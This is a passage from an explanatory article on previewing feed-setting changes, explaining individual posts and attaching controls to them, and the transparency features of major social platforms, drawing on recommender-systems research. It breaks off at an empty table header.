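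CLEAR checks every interest for sensitivity, whether the system inferred it or the user typed it, and shows an error message when it rejects a typed one. The check keeps some embarrassing entries out of the visible profile, but the underlying recommender can still learn from the behaviour that suggested a hidden interest, and the user has no entry to correct.

Such safeguards can also block the requests that matter most. Zhou and colleagues left 53 of 128 content warnings out of their main results because Llama often refused to write about them or misread them. This happened most often with prejudice, graphic imagery and some mental health topics, which many people have good reason to avoid. A feed could apply strict checks to what it infers and still accept almost any exclusion a user types. It could keep those exclusions behind a screen lock and pass them only to the filter.

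## Previewing what a changed setting would do to the feed

People can approve every preference in their settings and still dislike the feed those settings produce. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved the preferences that an interview had drawn out of them, and most added more, but they did not prefer the resulting feeds to a baseline that used fewer details. One felt that the interview feed hadn't listened to them "at all". The interview had revealed what people wanted, but often not which wishes mattered most. With a preview, a user could catch this kind of mistake before committing to it, because she would be judging posts instead of a list of rules.

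Designers use the word "preview" for three things, which can't all promise the same.

| | What the software does | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | ranks posts it has already collected under the new setting | exactly how the current feed would differ |
| Instant application | changes the real setting and offers an undo button | a real feed under the new setting, and a way back to the old settings |
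| Forecast | estimates the effect on posts that nobody has written yet | a likely range, which will sometimes be wrong |

Most of the research is about instant application. This isn't strictly a preview, because the change has already taken effect, but it often serves the same purpose.

### Replaying the change over the same posts

To replay a change, the software freezes the candidate pool and the time. It runs the ranker once with the current settings and once with a draft copy of those settings that includes the change. It compares the two lists and reports which posts enter the feed, which leave and which move. Pilot already reranks a stored pool after every edit, so a builder would only have to run the same code on an unsaved draft.

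The earlier five-post example shows what such a report would contain. Posts A and C match the climate rule, A and E match the favourite-author rule, D matches the politics rule, and B matches none. On the Balanced setting (g = 1.8), the feed shows A, B and C.

| Change | New feed | Enters | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| politics weight from −2 to −1 | A, B, C | none | none |
| politics weight from −2 to 0 | A, B, D | D | C |
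| Balanced to Timeless (g = 0.5) | A, C, E | E | B |
| Balanced to Fresh first (g = 2.8) | A, B, E | E | C |
| politics weight to 0, and Timeless | A, C, E | E | B |

Raising the politics weight to 0 has the same effect as deleting the rule, so D replaces C in the feed. A user reading the rule's name would not expect this change to remove a climate post.

The effects of the recency settings are even harder to guess. Under Timeless, E rises to −0.04, while B rises only to −0.46 because it had little age penalty to lose. Fresh first strengthens the age penalty, yet it also brings in E, but in place of C, because E is four hours newer than C.

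The last row shows why the software should replay all of a user's draft edits together. Previewed separately, the politics edit swaps C for D and the other edit swaps B for E, so she might expect to see A, D and E. When she makes both edits, C rises too far for D to overtake it, and the politics edit has no visible effect.

She can also use replay to find out how far to move a weight. Each post's score changes linearly with a weight, so the software can calculate where posts will swap places without trying every value. D enters the feed once the politics weight passes about −0.5, overtakes B at 0.33 and reaches the top at 2.48. Marks on the slider at those points would show that every setting from −2 to about −0.5 produces the same feed.

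Counts per rule help when the list is too long to read. This table gives the number of visible posts that match each rule. Post A counts twice because it matches two rules.

| Rule | Now | Politics at 0 | Timeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| climate | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| favourite author | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| politics | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The counts have to cover a stated part of the feed, such as the first 20 posts, because in a pool of 2,000 most changes of position happen far below anything the user will read.

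A single figure for how much the feed changes is less useful. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of posts that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Setting politics to 0 and switching to Timeless each reverse two of the ten pairs here, so both score 0.6, although the two changes bring in different posts and remove different posts.

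If the software doesn't hold the time fixed, it can credit a setting with changes that would have happened anyway. On the Balanced setting, with no new posts or edits, the feed would change from A, B, C to A, C, E after five hours, because B's advantage over older posts shrinks as they all age. Timeless produces that same feed now, so a preview that compared this morning's feed with this afternoon's replay would wrongly attribute the change to the new setting.

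Random choices cause a similar problem. If the feed includes a few posts as experiments, both runs should use the same random draws. If a language model scores the posts, as in Bonsai, the builder can rank the pool twice under the old settings to see how much the lists differ. If two of the first 20 posts typically change between these runs, the user learns very little from a preview in which two posts change.

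Replay is most valuable for exclusion filters because it may be the user's last chance to see the posts a filter removes. In Pilot's second study, one participant excluded a dietary term by keyword and emptied the feed. A preview would have shown the empty feed before the filter took effect, along with the useful posts it would remove just for mentioning the term.

### Applying the change and offering an undo

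Pilot itself applies changes instantly. On one screen, the controls stay open and the feed refreshes as the user edits them, and a later version lets her undo changes. In Goyal and colleagues' first study, three of the seven participants said that seeing the feed change right after an edit built their confidence. Instant updates worked best for filters, whose effects are obvious, and least well for weights, which may only reorder a few posts. A list of the posts that moved would probably help most with weights, because people miss those changes.

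The drawback is that users discover a bad edit by reading the feed it produced. Six of the ten people in the second study noticed a problem this way, and each time the edit had changed the feed in the right direction but by too much. One person asked for a few food posts and got almost nothing but food posts. Replay could have shown that increase beforehand, and it would also have shown two participants what they wanted to know about the effect of a rule change.

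An undo button restores the settings but not necessarily the feed. If the user in the example sets politics to 0 and changes it back five hours later, she gets A, C, E even if no new posts have arrived. If the ranker learns from behaviour, later rankings may also reflect what she liked or skipped during the trial. If other people subscribe to her feed, they will have seen the changed version too.

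These drawbacks are minor for a small change to a weight, and a user may well prefer trying the change to studying a comparison. Users should see a replay before they apply an exclusion filter, because undo only helps if they notice that posts are missing.

### Sliders and what-if profiles in music and film

Recommenders for music and films had live controls long before feeds did. *TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) presented a music recommender with three columns. The left column listed the bands a user liked on Facebook, each with a slider. The middle held related Wikipedia pages, Facebook friends with similar tastes and Twitter experts, and the right held the recommendations. Lines between the columns showed where each recommendation came from. As a user dragged the Pink Floyd slider to the right, the category "English Rock Music Groups" rose, and so did the Beatles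 and Radiohead.

Thirty-two people used three versions of the interface, then rated recommendations from each version and from six automatic methods. The first version let them adjust only their own bands. The second added the middle column, and the third also showed the recommendations changing. The third scored highest of all nine methods, at 7.54 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The best automatic method scored about 6.0, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027).

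Bostandjiev and colleagues call this an unfair comparison, because people could keep adjusting until they liked what they saw. But that is the effect a study of previews should measure. It is better to compare the second and third versions, which had the same sliders and differed in whether people could see the results. Bostandjiev and colleagues report that the third version did better, but give no significance test for that pair. People may also have rated a list more generously because they had just shaped it.

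In *Hypothetical Recommendation*, Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015) came closer to isolating the effect. They asked people to copy an old film profile from a service such as Netflix or IMDb and update it by adding, deleting and re-rating films. One group saw new recommendations after every edit, and the other edited without feedback. The edits were "what-if" changes because they affected only the copy.

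People with feedback rated the recommendations' accuracy 16% higher after editing (p = 0.075, short of the usual 0.05 threshold), while people without it saw no real difference. The measured error stayed the same on average in the feedback group, so Schaffer and colleagues conclude that live feedback makes people overvalue their edits. Any preview carries that risk, but their conclusion is open to doubt because they measured error as the gap between the rating the system predicted and the rating the person gave. A list of films that the system correctly predicts someone will find mediocre has no error by this measure, so some of the people who thought their lists had improved may have been right.

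Feedback also seemed to help people choose what to delete. In a subgroup of 48, each deletion cut the error by more than 4% on average for people with feedback, but brought no useful reduction for people without it. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that users spotted a bad recommendation and used the interface to find the film responsible, so the improvement may be due to tracing as much as to previews.

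Another weakness is that the study's analysis covers only 129 of the more than 300 people who started it, partly because it excluded those who made too few edits. If live feedback affected how many edits people made, the two groups were no longer comparable after this exclusion.

Other systems of the time used simpler controls. *Blended Recommending* (2015) describes MyMovieMixer, which let users weight criteria for films and updated the ranked list immediately. Harper's *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* reports on a 2015 prototype on the film site MovieLens, where buttons for "more popular" and "less popular" changed the list at once. Users found their adjusted lists more helpful and a better fit than the originals. Most wanted more popular films and a minority wanted more obscure ones, so no single default would have suited everyone. But every user watched the list change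 while adjusting it, so the study can't separate the benefit of the buttons from the benefit of seeing their effect.

### Live sliders on a social feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues brought this kind of control to people's own X feeds. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on nineteen values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Users set a slider between −1 and 1 for each value they cared about, and the feed reordered as they moved it. A post's overall score was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the slider setting for that value.

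The experiment then tested whether the settings carried over to other posts, which is what a user needs from a preview. Each of 250 people adjusted the sliders on one set of posts. They then saw four pairs of feeds made from different posts, with one feed in each pair ranked by their settings and the other in X's order, and tried to pick out their own. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more than one were right 61.5% of the time.

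Even after seeing their settings work on one set of posts, people who had combined several values often couldn't recognise the feed those settings produced from another set. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think several competing values are harder to reason about. Someone might still be happy with a feed she couldn't pick out of a pair.

Every group in this experiment had live reordering, so the experiment can't show what effect live reordering had. A limited search found no controlled study of a social feed in which all users had the same controls but only some had a preview. The film study by Schaffer and colleagues is the closest.

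### Why forecasts go wrong

Replay can show a user that her politics edit would replace C with D in her current feed. She probably cares more about next week's feed, which is harder to predict for four reasons.

Most obviously, the pool of posts changes. The politics edit brings in one post today because the pool contains only one about politics. During an election, it might bring in a dozen.

A new rule may also need posts that the feed never fetched. If the pool contains no posts about pottery, replaying the feed with a weight of +3 on pottery shows no change, even if the system would respond to the new interest by searching for matching posts.

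Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, faced this problem when they studied Facebook during an Italian election campaign. Six automated accounts followed the same thirty pages, and a browser extension recorded the posts Facebook showed them. The recordings didn't include posts Facebook had left out, so the researchers used a second dataset of everything the pages had published to study what other filters would have shown. This was manageable for thirty pages and accounts with no friends. A feed that draws on a whole network can't store everything, so its preview should run the search that the new rule would trigger and add the results to the draft's pool. It should leave out anything posted after the frozen time, or the comparison will mix the rule's effect with the effect of new posts.

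With a learned ranker, replay can show the immediate effect of adding a "not interested" tap to the user's history, but not the delayed effect of the tap on the model's next version, which doesn't exist yet.

Finally, the user's reactions change what the feed shows her later. If she skips pottery videos, for example, the software will predict less engagement with pottery. To forecast next week's feed, it would have to predict how she will react to posts she hasn't seen. That is hard to do from her past behaviour, and she may have asked for pottery because that behaviour gave the software little evidence of her interest in it.

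### Stating a preview's uncertainty

A builder can make a modest forecast by replaying a changed setting over several past pools instead of one. Suppose the software replays the politics edit over the last ten days and counts how many political posts it would have added to the first 20 each day. In an invented example, the counts are 1, 2, 0, 3, 2, 1, 2, 9, 2 and 1. The average is 2.3, but users can't tell from it that one day, the most important one, would have had nine. A more useful message would be "on most days this would have added one to three political posts, but on the day of the local election it would have added nine."

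At the earlier estimate of 600 kilobytes of traces per pool, ten daily pools take up 6 megabytes per user. The traces record which rules each post matched, so they are enough to test a new weight on an existing rule. To test a new keyword, the software needs the posts' text, which the feed may have deleted for good reason. In that case, the software can replay only the current pool and should label the preview as covering one day.

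Zürn, Eiband and Buschek (2020), in *What if?*, suggest a related control that holds either the user's profile or the content fixed in time. The ten-day replay applies new settings to old posts. Applying old settings to today's posts would help someone who thinks her feed has got worse. If last month's settings produce an equally bad feed today, her recent edits are probably not the cause. Zürn and colleagues leave open how often people would use such controls.

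The preview's wording should distinguish calculated results from predictions. "In your current feed, D would replace C" is exact, so it needs no hedge. "Over the last ten days" makes clear that the range comes from past data. If the ranker learns from behaviour, the preview should add that the effect may grow or fade depending on what the user likes and skips. It shouldn't put a percentage on that change unless the builder has compared earlier forecasts with what users later saw.

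A result of zero needs the most care because it could mean that the pool contains no matching posts, that the matching posts still rank too low to appear, or that the tagging model failed and the software can't tell which posts match. If a user asks for pottery and the pool has none, the preview should show "none of the 2,000 posts collected today mention pottery" next to a button that searches for more. If it shows only "no change", the user may reasonably conclude that the control is broken.

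## Writing the explanation on a post and attaching a control to it

A preview helps a user who already has a change in mind. More often, a user sees a post she doesn't want and has to work out what to change. A short explanation with a control beside it can help. The designer has to choose which of the post's causes to name, how much detail to give, whether to always show the explanation, and what the control changes.

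### What the explanation is for

These choices depend on the explanation's aim. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*. The right-hand column below gives invented lines for post C, the ten-hour-old climate post ranked third in the running example.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | A line for post C |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | explain how the system works | "+2 for your climate rule, −4.47 for age" |
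| Scrutability | let users correct the system | "Matched the word 'climate'. Wrong match?" |
| Trust | increase users' confidence | "Ranked only by settings you chose" |
| Effectiveness | help users make good decisions | "Summarises a report, with no new data" |
| Persuasiveness | convince users to try the item | "The climate thread everyone is sharing" |
| Efficiency | help users decide faster | "Climate, two-minute read" |
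| Satisfaction | make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "Something good for your coffee break" |

The aims of an explanation can conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that persuasion can lead users to make worse decisions, and that transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of the workings it reveals. An honest explanation on post B, which matched none of the user's rules, may well make the feed look carelessly assembled.

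An actionable explanation needs the first two aims most, but an explanation can do well on the others without them. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, argued that an explanation should help users judge an item, not sell it to them. In their test, a person rates an item from the explanation alone, then tries it and rates it again:

error = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

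Tintarev and Masthoff tested explanations for films and cameras by subtracting the rating each person ended up giving an item from the rating they had expected to give it. Someone who expects to give a film five stars but ends up giving it two has an error of +3, which means the explanation oversold the film. Explanations tailored to the features each person cared about made people worse at judging items, although people may have found them more satisfying.

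In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020), crowd workers recommended films to strangers and wrote each explanation with one of the seven aims in mind. The recipients then rated the explanations on all seven. Scores for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency tended to rise and fall together, while transparency and scrutability were more distinct. For comparison, recipients also rated a plain, non-personalized synopsis. When they judged one film at a time, the synopsis scored 3.16 out of 4 for helping them tell how much they would like the film, higher than any of the personal explanations. It scored lowest for transparency, at 2.76.

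Each kind of explanation got only about 30 ratings. Nobody watched a film in the study, so even the effectiveness score measures only how helpful the text seemed. But if a feed's users rate explanations by how much they like them, a summary of the post could easily score higher than an account of why it appeared.

Even accurate remarks can steer people. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) asked 129 people to choose between three films they hadn't seen. A recommender had predicted that one would suit them well, one moderately and one least. Each film came with four remarks drawn from real reviews, normally two for and two against. People chose the middle film 28% of the time when its remarks were balanced and 42% when they were mostly or entirely favourable. They chose the least suitable film 38% of the time when its remarks leaned favourable,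 about as often as they chose the most suitable one when its remarks leaned unfavourable (37%). These figures have margins of seven to nine points, and the suitability scores were only predictions, but the results suggest that a feed can promote a post by listing only its attractions.

### Which cause to name, and how much to say

The running example's feed shows A, B and C. Suppose the trace shows that B came from the user's science list.

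| Post | Poor explanation | Better explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Because you asked for climate posts" | "First because of your favourite-author and climate rules. Without them, it would be second." | hide this post, or choose what to see less of |
| B | "Recommended for you" | "Posted 30 minutes ago, from your science list. Matches none of your rules." | preview the Timeless setting, or edit the list |
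| C | "Because you care about the environment" | "Here because of your climate rule (+2). At +1.7, a post by your favourite author would replace it." | slider for the climate rule |

The poor line for A suggests that deleting the climate rule would remove the post, which it wouldn't. The one for B would fit any post in any feed. The one for C describes the user's character and gives her no setting to change.

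C also depends on the politics rule, which keeps a newer post out. The short line omits this because weakening that rule would replace C with a post on a subject she wanted less of, whereas lowering the climate weight to 1.7 would replace it with a post by an author she likes. It makes sense to first discard any cause whose removal would make no difference, then name the one she could change with the fewest unwanted effects. The remaining causes can go in a longer explanation that opens when she taps.

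For A, there is no more reason to put one rule first than the other. Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, offer a way to choose. They asked 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter to sort ten posts from their own feeds by how much they wanted to see them, and to write down why. Seventeen put features of the account ahead of features of the content, so it makes sense to name the author first. Five of the other seven were TikTok users, so explanations in a feed of short videos might work better if they started with the topic.

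Tintarev and Masthoff point out that listing many features takes up space and slows decisions, which matters more in a feed than in a film catalogue. A designer who followed user ratings would write longer explanations. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, showed 216 people a selection of machine-written film explanations, and those that were longer and harder to read tended to score higher. However, someone scrolling past forty posts probably doesn't have as much time to read each explanation as people who are asked to rate them.

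Feng and colleagues found that people moved between idle browsing and looking for something in particular, often within the same app. They recommend controls that are available but not intrusive, and one of their designs puts an "Explain" option on the posts it recommends in feeds built from a user's saved preferences. A feed could reasonably show the reason without a tap in two cases. The first is when a recent edit brought in the post, because the user is probably checking whether the edit worked. The second is when the feed is showing the post as an experiment, because the user may otherwise assume that her own settings put it there.

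### What "less like this" refers to

If the user taps "less like this" on post A, she could be objecting to the post, its subject or its author. The software has to determine which, and whether she wants fewer such posts or none, because each interpretation produces a different feed.

| Interpretation | Change | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| not this post | hide A | B, C, E |
| less about climate | climate weight from +2 to −2 | B, E, A |
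| nothing about climate | exclude climate | B, E, D |
| less from this author | author weight from +1 to −1 | A, B, C |
| nothing from this author | exclude the author | B, C, D |

Two of these changes leave A in the feed, and one has no visible effect. Both exclusions bring in D, the politics post. This pool is tiny, and a larger one would offer better replacements, but the software's choice would still be a guess at what she meant. She might also object to the tone or the source, and this feed has no rules for either.

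The 411 reasons that people wrote for Feng and colleagues show how specific such objections can be. Each paired a feature of the post, such as its author or hashtags, with what mattered about it, such as "is someone I know from in-person interactions". People often had mixed feelings about a post. One Instagram user wanted to stop seeing a certain kind of offensive picture without muting the person who posted it, but the app had no way to express that. A TikTok user had no interest in the Grammy Awards but wanted to keep posts about them to stay up to date.

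Feng and colleagues propose an "exploded" view of a post. After a user reacts to the post, it separates into its author, text, images, hashtags and inferred topics, each with a plus and a minus button. Their example is a post asking for restaurant tips, with the topics "New York City", "East Village" and "Restaurants". Someone tired of restaurant tips can reject "Restaurants" and still see news about the city. The inferred topics have rounded corners to distinguish them from what the post contains, which is useful because the software may have inferred them wrongly.

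The buttons record which part of the post someone dislikes, but not why. Feng and colleagues left out the second half of each reason to avoid overburdening users. For the Instagram user, a minus on the image would identify the picture as the problem, but not the kind of picture to avoid. The feed would need a more specific label, such as "graphic injury", or a box for typing one. The example also has no button for tone, source or language. In Pilot's study, the participant who rejected posts in a language they couldn't read got a rule against art and design. They would have needed a language button.

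Feng and colleagues did not test this view with users, and 24 people are too few to show how common each kind of objection is. A builder can still use the idea cautiously. "Less like this" could at first hide only that post, then offer its author, topics, language and source as labels. When the user picks one, the feed can show which posts would replace the ones she would lose before it applies her choice to other posts.

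### Taking it back

If a control removes a post, it may also remove the explanation and the undo button. The feed should leave a line in the post's place, such as "Climate lowered from +2 to +1.7. Undo". Naming the rule and both values lets the user catch a misunderstanding immediately. If the ranker also learns from taps, undo must restore the weight and remove the tap from the user's history.

She may notice the mistake only days later. In the designs by Feng and colleagues, each choice goes into a list of preferences, and typed requests appear on a timeline where users can delete one or all of them. Some choices should expire on their own. One participant wanted to mute a category for a day, and another had lately felt overwhelmed by posts from people further along in their careers. An option to see less of something "for today" would suit both better than a permanent rule they would have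 to remember to delete.

### Posts that are not on the screen

*Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) lists five questions that explanations can answer: what, why, how, what if and why not. A feed can answer "why" with a line on the post. Users can't see a line on a hidden post, so the feed can address "why not" by ending each batch with a line such as "2 posts hidden by your rules" that opens a list of them.

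If two filters hid the same post, as "GPT" and "crypto" did in the earlier traces, the list needs to name both. Beside each entry, the user needs a button to show that post once and another to edit the rule. Showing the post once is safer when the filter usually works and hid one post by mistake.

The list should keep the posts out of view at first, because someone who has excluded posts about miscarriage does not want to find them collected in one place and may not want to see the word either. The collapsed list can show only the number of hidden posts. One tap can then reveal the rule's name, and a second tap the post.

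Posts that ranked too low to appear need different wording because no rule hid them. If the user asks about D, the feed could answer, "This would appear if you raised your politics weight from −2 to about −0.5. It would replace a climate post." The feed should give such answers only on request, since a pool of 2,000 posts has too many low-ranked posts to list.

### When the reason is sensitive

Feng and colleagues interviewed a TikTok user who had ended up on "autism TikTok" without a diagnosis. The user found this "weird" and didn't know how it had happened. An explanation such as "because you're interested in autism" might only make it worse, because it states a conclusion about the user that anyone looking over their shoulder could read.

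It is better to describe what the user did, if the record supports it, as in "you watched three videos tagged 'autism'". The user can check that and see that curiosity or an accidental replay might explain the views. The feed can show this wording only after a tap and put a neutral label, such as "based on videos you watched", on the post itself.

The control should not ask the user to confirm or deny anything. A button reading "I'm not autistic" would collect the kind of information that the wording tries to avoid, whether or not the user pressed it. "Remove these views" and "show less of this topic" give the user the same control without asking for that information. If the feed withholds a sensitive reason, it can tell the user so. It shouldn't substitute a harmless reason that had no effect, because the user may act on it.

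### Reasons written by a language model

A template can produce every explanation suggested here for posts A, B and C by filling in rules, weights and replacement posts from the trace. A language model writes more naturally and can condense a long list of causes, but it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the ranking. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* that Amazon and Instagram have begun to show reasons for recommendations, and that most systems still add these reasons after choosing what to recommend.

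Wardatzky and colleagues show that an invented reason can be convincing. Their recommender follows links between films, such as from *Interstellar*, which a user had watched, through the category "drama film" to *Dark Water*. A language model wrote explanations from varying amounts of information, and people rated five versions on six qualities, including transparency and whether the explanation would help them spot wrong recommendations.

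The version based only on the recommender's path came last, with an average of 3.12 out of 5. The highest-rated version, at 3.63, came from a model that was given neither the user's history nor an account of how the recommender worked. Its prompt contained the film's title, a description of the user as an occasional film watcher with no technical knowledge, and an instruction to increase transparency. Without the user's history, this model and two others made up past viewing or a favourite genre.

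This doesn't prove that people prefer explanations with invented details, because the path-only explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words, and longer texts generally scored higher. The raters were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, so they couldn't check the invented history against their own memory. A real user would probably notice a film she had never watched, but "you enjoy tense dramas" is vague enough for most people to accept. Using models as raters didn't solve the problem, because the fourteen that Wardatzky and colleagues tried also put the path-only version last on average.

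According to *FIRE* (2025), many systems learn to write explanations by imitating reviews. Reviews describe what someone thought of an item, so the explanations tend towards generic praise and irrelevant detail. *RobustExplain* (Zhang and Friedman, 2026) found that explanations from four models were only moderately stable when a user's history contained noise such as accidental clicks. A stray click could therefore change the reason on the screen without changing the post's rank.

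Giving the model better evidence helps, but the evidence has to be about what caused the post to appear. In *CIRR* (2025), explanations written after the fact cited 54% of the evidence the system had retrieved, compared with 87% for a method designed to use it. A system can retrieve and cite evidence that made no difference to the ranking, so *CIRR* also measures how far performance drops when key evidence is removed. *HELM* (2026) sensibly scores faithfulness and actionability separately, but its automated check compares an explanation's claims with the item's properties. "This post is about climate" would pass that check for post A, even though A would be in the feed without the climate rule.

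Cahlik and colleagues start from the deletion test instead. They give the model the past actions whose removal changes the recommendation, along with a sample of the user's other actions for contrast. As described earlier, the resulting phrases still lost much of the original list, so users still need access to the exact actions.

Park and colleagues have the model generate a reason together with its recommendation, but this doesn't show that the reason determined the choice. Where a feed has a trace, the software can let the model choose the phrasing and then check every rule, number and post it mentions against the record. If anything doesn't match, the feed can use the template instead. Causal phrases such as "because of" and "without this rule" should always come from the deletion test, since a model can name a real rule and still be wrong about the rule's effect.

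## What large platforms show users, and what the law requires

Instagram now labels some posts with an interest, such as "From Running", and users can tap the label to change that interest. This is close to the combination of explanation and control described in the previous section. Most notices on large platforms offer much less, and the law mainly requires general descriptions of how feeds work.

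### Meta's "Your Algorithm"

The label is part of Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which the app's owner, Meta, launched in December 2025. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature began in Reels, the short-video feed. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one, and each change applies to all three feeds.

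The label traces a post to an entry in a preference store and puts a control beside it. But Instagram says only that the app recommended the post "based on" the interest, which could mean that the post matched the interest or that it wouldn't have appeared otherwise. A user who has watched many running videos might delete "Running" and keep seeing them, just as football stayed on top in the earlier pottery example. The user can't tell from the label whether this will happen.

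Your Algorithm also has a feature somewhat like a preview. Social Media Today reported that tapping an interest shows example videos in that category, so a user could discover that "running" includes videos about running a business. The examples don't show which posts would enter or leave her feed if she changed that interest.

The controls cover topics but not the accounts that posts come from. According to the headline of Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, users can't use this personalization to get more posts from accounts they follow. Yet most people in the study by Feng and colleagues put the account ahead of the content. In remarks quoted by Social Media Today, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that following used to be a meaningful way for people to shape their feeds, but that as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working".

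Facebook got its own version in October 2026. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, reports that users can describe what they want in ordinary language, the app may ask follow-up questions, and Meta put the new tools in the three-dot menu on every post. Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session. If they do, users can try a change and see how it affects their feed, which is the instant application described earlier rather than a replay.

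After the launch, Meta published a technical explanation on its engineering blog. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, highlights that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period, as it does in Meta's CLEAR. Someone who adds pottery, sees plenty of it and then sees less could easily think the app has dropped her request. Few users will look for the explanation on an engineering blog, but an end date beside the entry would prevent that misunderstanding.

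### Meta's other controls

Many older controls exist alongside Your Algorithm. Meta's *User Control* page, updated in March 2026, describes them in enough detail to compare what Meta says each one does.

| Control | What it changes | Effect that Meta states |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | feedback to the ranker | the systems take it into account |
| X on a Facebook post | hides the post and trains the ranker | fewer posts like it |
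| Hidden Words | an exclusion filter | hides posts containing the chosen words or emojis |
| Snooze suggested posts | removes a source | no suggested posts for 30 days |
| Favorites | limits the feed to chosen sources | posts from the accounts the user picked |

The promises about filters and sources are exact enough for users to check. In Meta's example, a vegetarian hides the word "steak". If a suggested post with "steak" in the caption then appears, the user can tell that the filter has failed. Users can't tell from the screen whether Meta "takes into account" their input. Meta makes these vaguer promises about controls that feed a learned model, and it may not be able to say in advance how the model will respond. But it could at least say which feature of the post the model will treat as unwanted.

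### "Why am I seeing this?"

Meta and TikTok also explain, on request, why a user was shown a particular post. In 2023, according to Gizbot, Meta began extending its "Why Am I Seeing This?" notice to Reels on Facebook and Instagram and to Instagram's Explore page. Users can tap a reel to learn how their previous activity may have influenced the system's decision to show it.

TikTok (2022) announced a similar notice, "Why this video", which users reach by opening the share panel and tapping a question mark. iPhone in Canada's *TikTok Details How it Recommends Videos For You* lists possible reasons, including what users have watched, liked, shared, commented on or searched for, the accounts they follow, and content that is recent or popular in their region. Users can change which accounts they follow, and perhaps their watch history, but not their region.

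TikTok's wording is also cautious. Social Media Today pointed out that the notice introduces its reasons with "may include". Because the notice lists only things that may have mattered, it can't be wrong about whether any one of them did, and it gives users no reason to expect that changing one will have an effect. Mousavi and colleagues found that the reasons themselves can still be false.

### Threads, YouTube, X and Bluesky

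On Threads, Meta's text-based app, users' requests to change their feeds were at first public. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user begins a post with "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of, and the app adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports, citing the head of Threads, Connor Hayes, that posts shown because of a request carry a line of text explaining this. Hayes also said that Threads rejects a request if the content isn't allowed or recommendable, or if the app doesn't have enough of it. When there are too few posts, rejecting the request is better than accepting it and changing nothing, because the user learns that the control isn't broken.

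The three-day limit is clear, but a request may affect the feed for longer. Hayes added that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. A user who asks for basketball during the finals and likes forty posts may still see basketball posts a month later, when the request and the line explaining it are gone. A request for less of a topic leaves no such line, because the posts it removed aren't on the screen.

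Public requests are also a poor way to avoid a sensitive subject. In June 2026 Threads added "Your Algo", which Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* describes as building on the February tool. Requests made through Your Algo are private, and users can make them last one, three or seven days, according to NDTV.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* surveys what other companies offer. YouTube has experimented with "Your Custom Feed", where people type what they want more or less of. TikTok has a Manage Topics section with sliders for categories of content, and a way to reset the whole feed. Elon Musk announced that X users would be able to ask the company's chatbot, Grok, to adjust their timelines. Bluesky lets people replace the feed with one that an independent developer built.

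X published its ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, but publishing it doesn't show users why a particular post appears in their feed. On Bluesky, the quality of an explanation depends on who built the feed, as the contrast between Pilot and Bonsai shows.

The table compares these features with the three functions that El Malki and colleagues proposed. "None described" means that neither the company's announcements nor the press reports mention such a function, although the app may have one.

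| App and feature | Traces a post to a stated preference | Previews a change | Explains a single post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | to a listed interest | sample videos for a topic only | label on some posts |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | none described | none described | through a separate notice |
| Threads, Dear Algo | to a request | none described | line of text on requested posts |
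| TikTok, "Why this video" | mostly to behaviour instead | none described | possible reasons, on request |
| YouTube, Your Custom Feed | none described | none described | none described |
| X, requests to Grok | none described | none described | none described |
| Bluesky, custom feeds | depends on the feed | depends on the feed | depends on the feed |

Previewing is the rarest of the three, although a platform that can rerank a feed within a session already has most of what it needs to replay one.

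### What 210 notices have in common

Announcements describe the best features rather than typical ones. Guo and Wei (2026) took a broader view in *Behind the Feed*. They searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and collected every element that explained a decision about ranking, advertising or moderation, gave its source, or offered a way to act on it. They found 210 notices of 74 distinct types, and took screenshots and recorded the steps needed to reach each one.

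They classified each notice in three ways. *Design form* covers where the notice appears, what triggers it, how long it stays and how many actions it takes to reach. *Information content* covers the kind of decision, the kind of explanation, and how specific and traceable it is. *User agency* covers what the user can do in response, whether she can contest the decision, and whether the notice states the consequences of her choice.

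| Decision | Notices | Visible beside the decision | Traceable | Contestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
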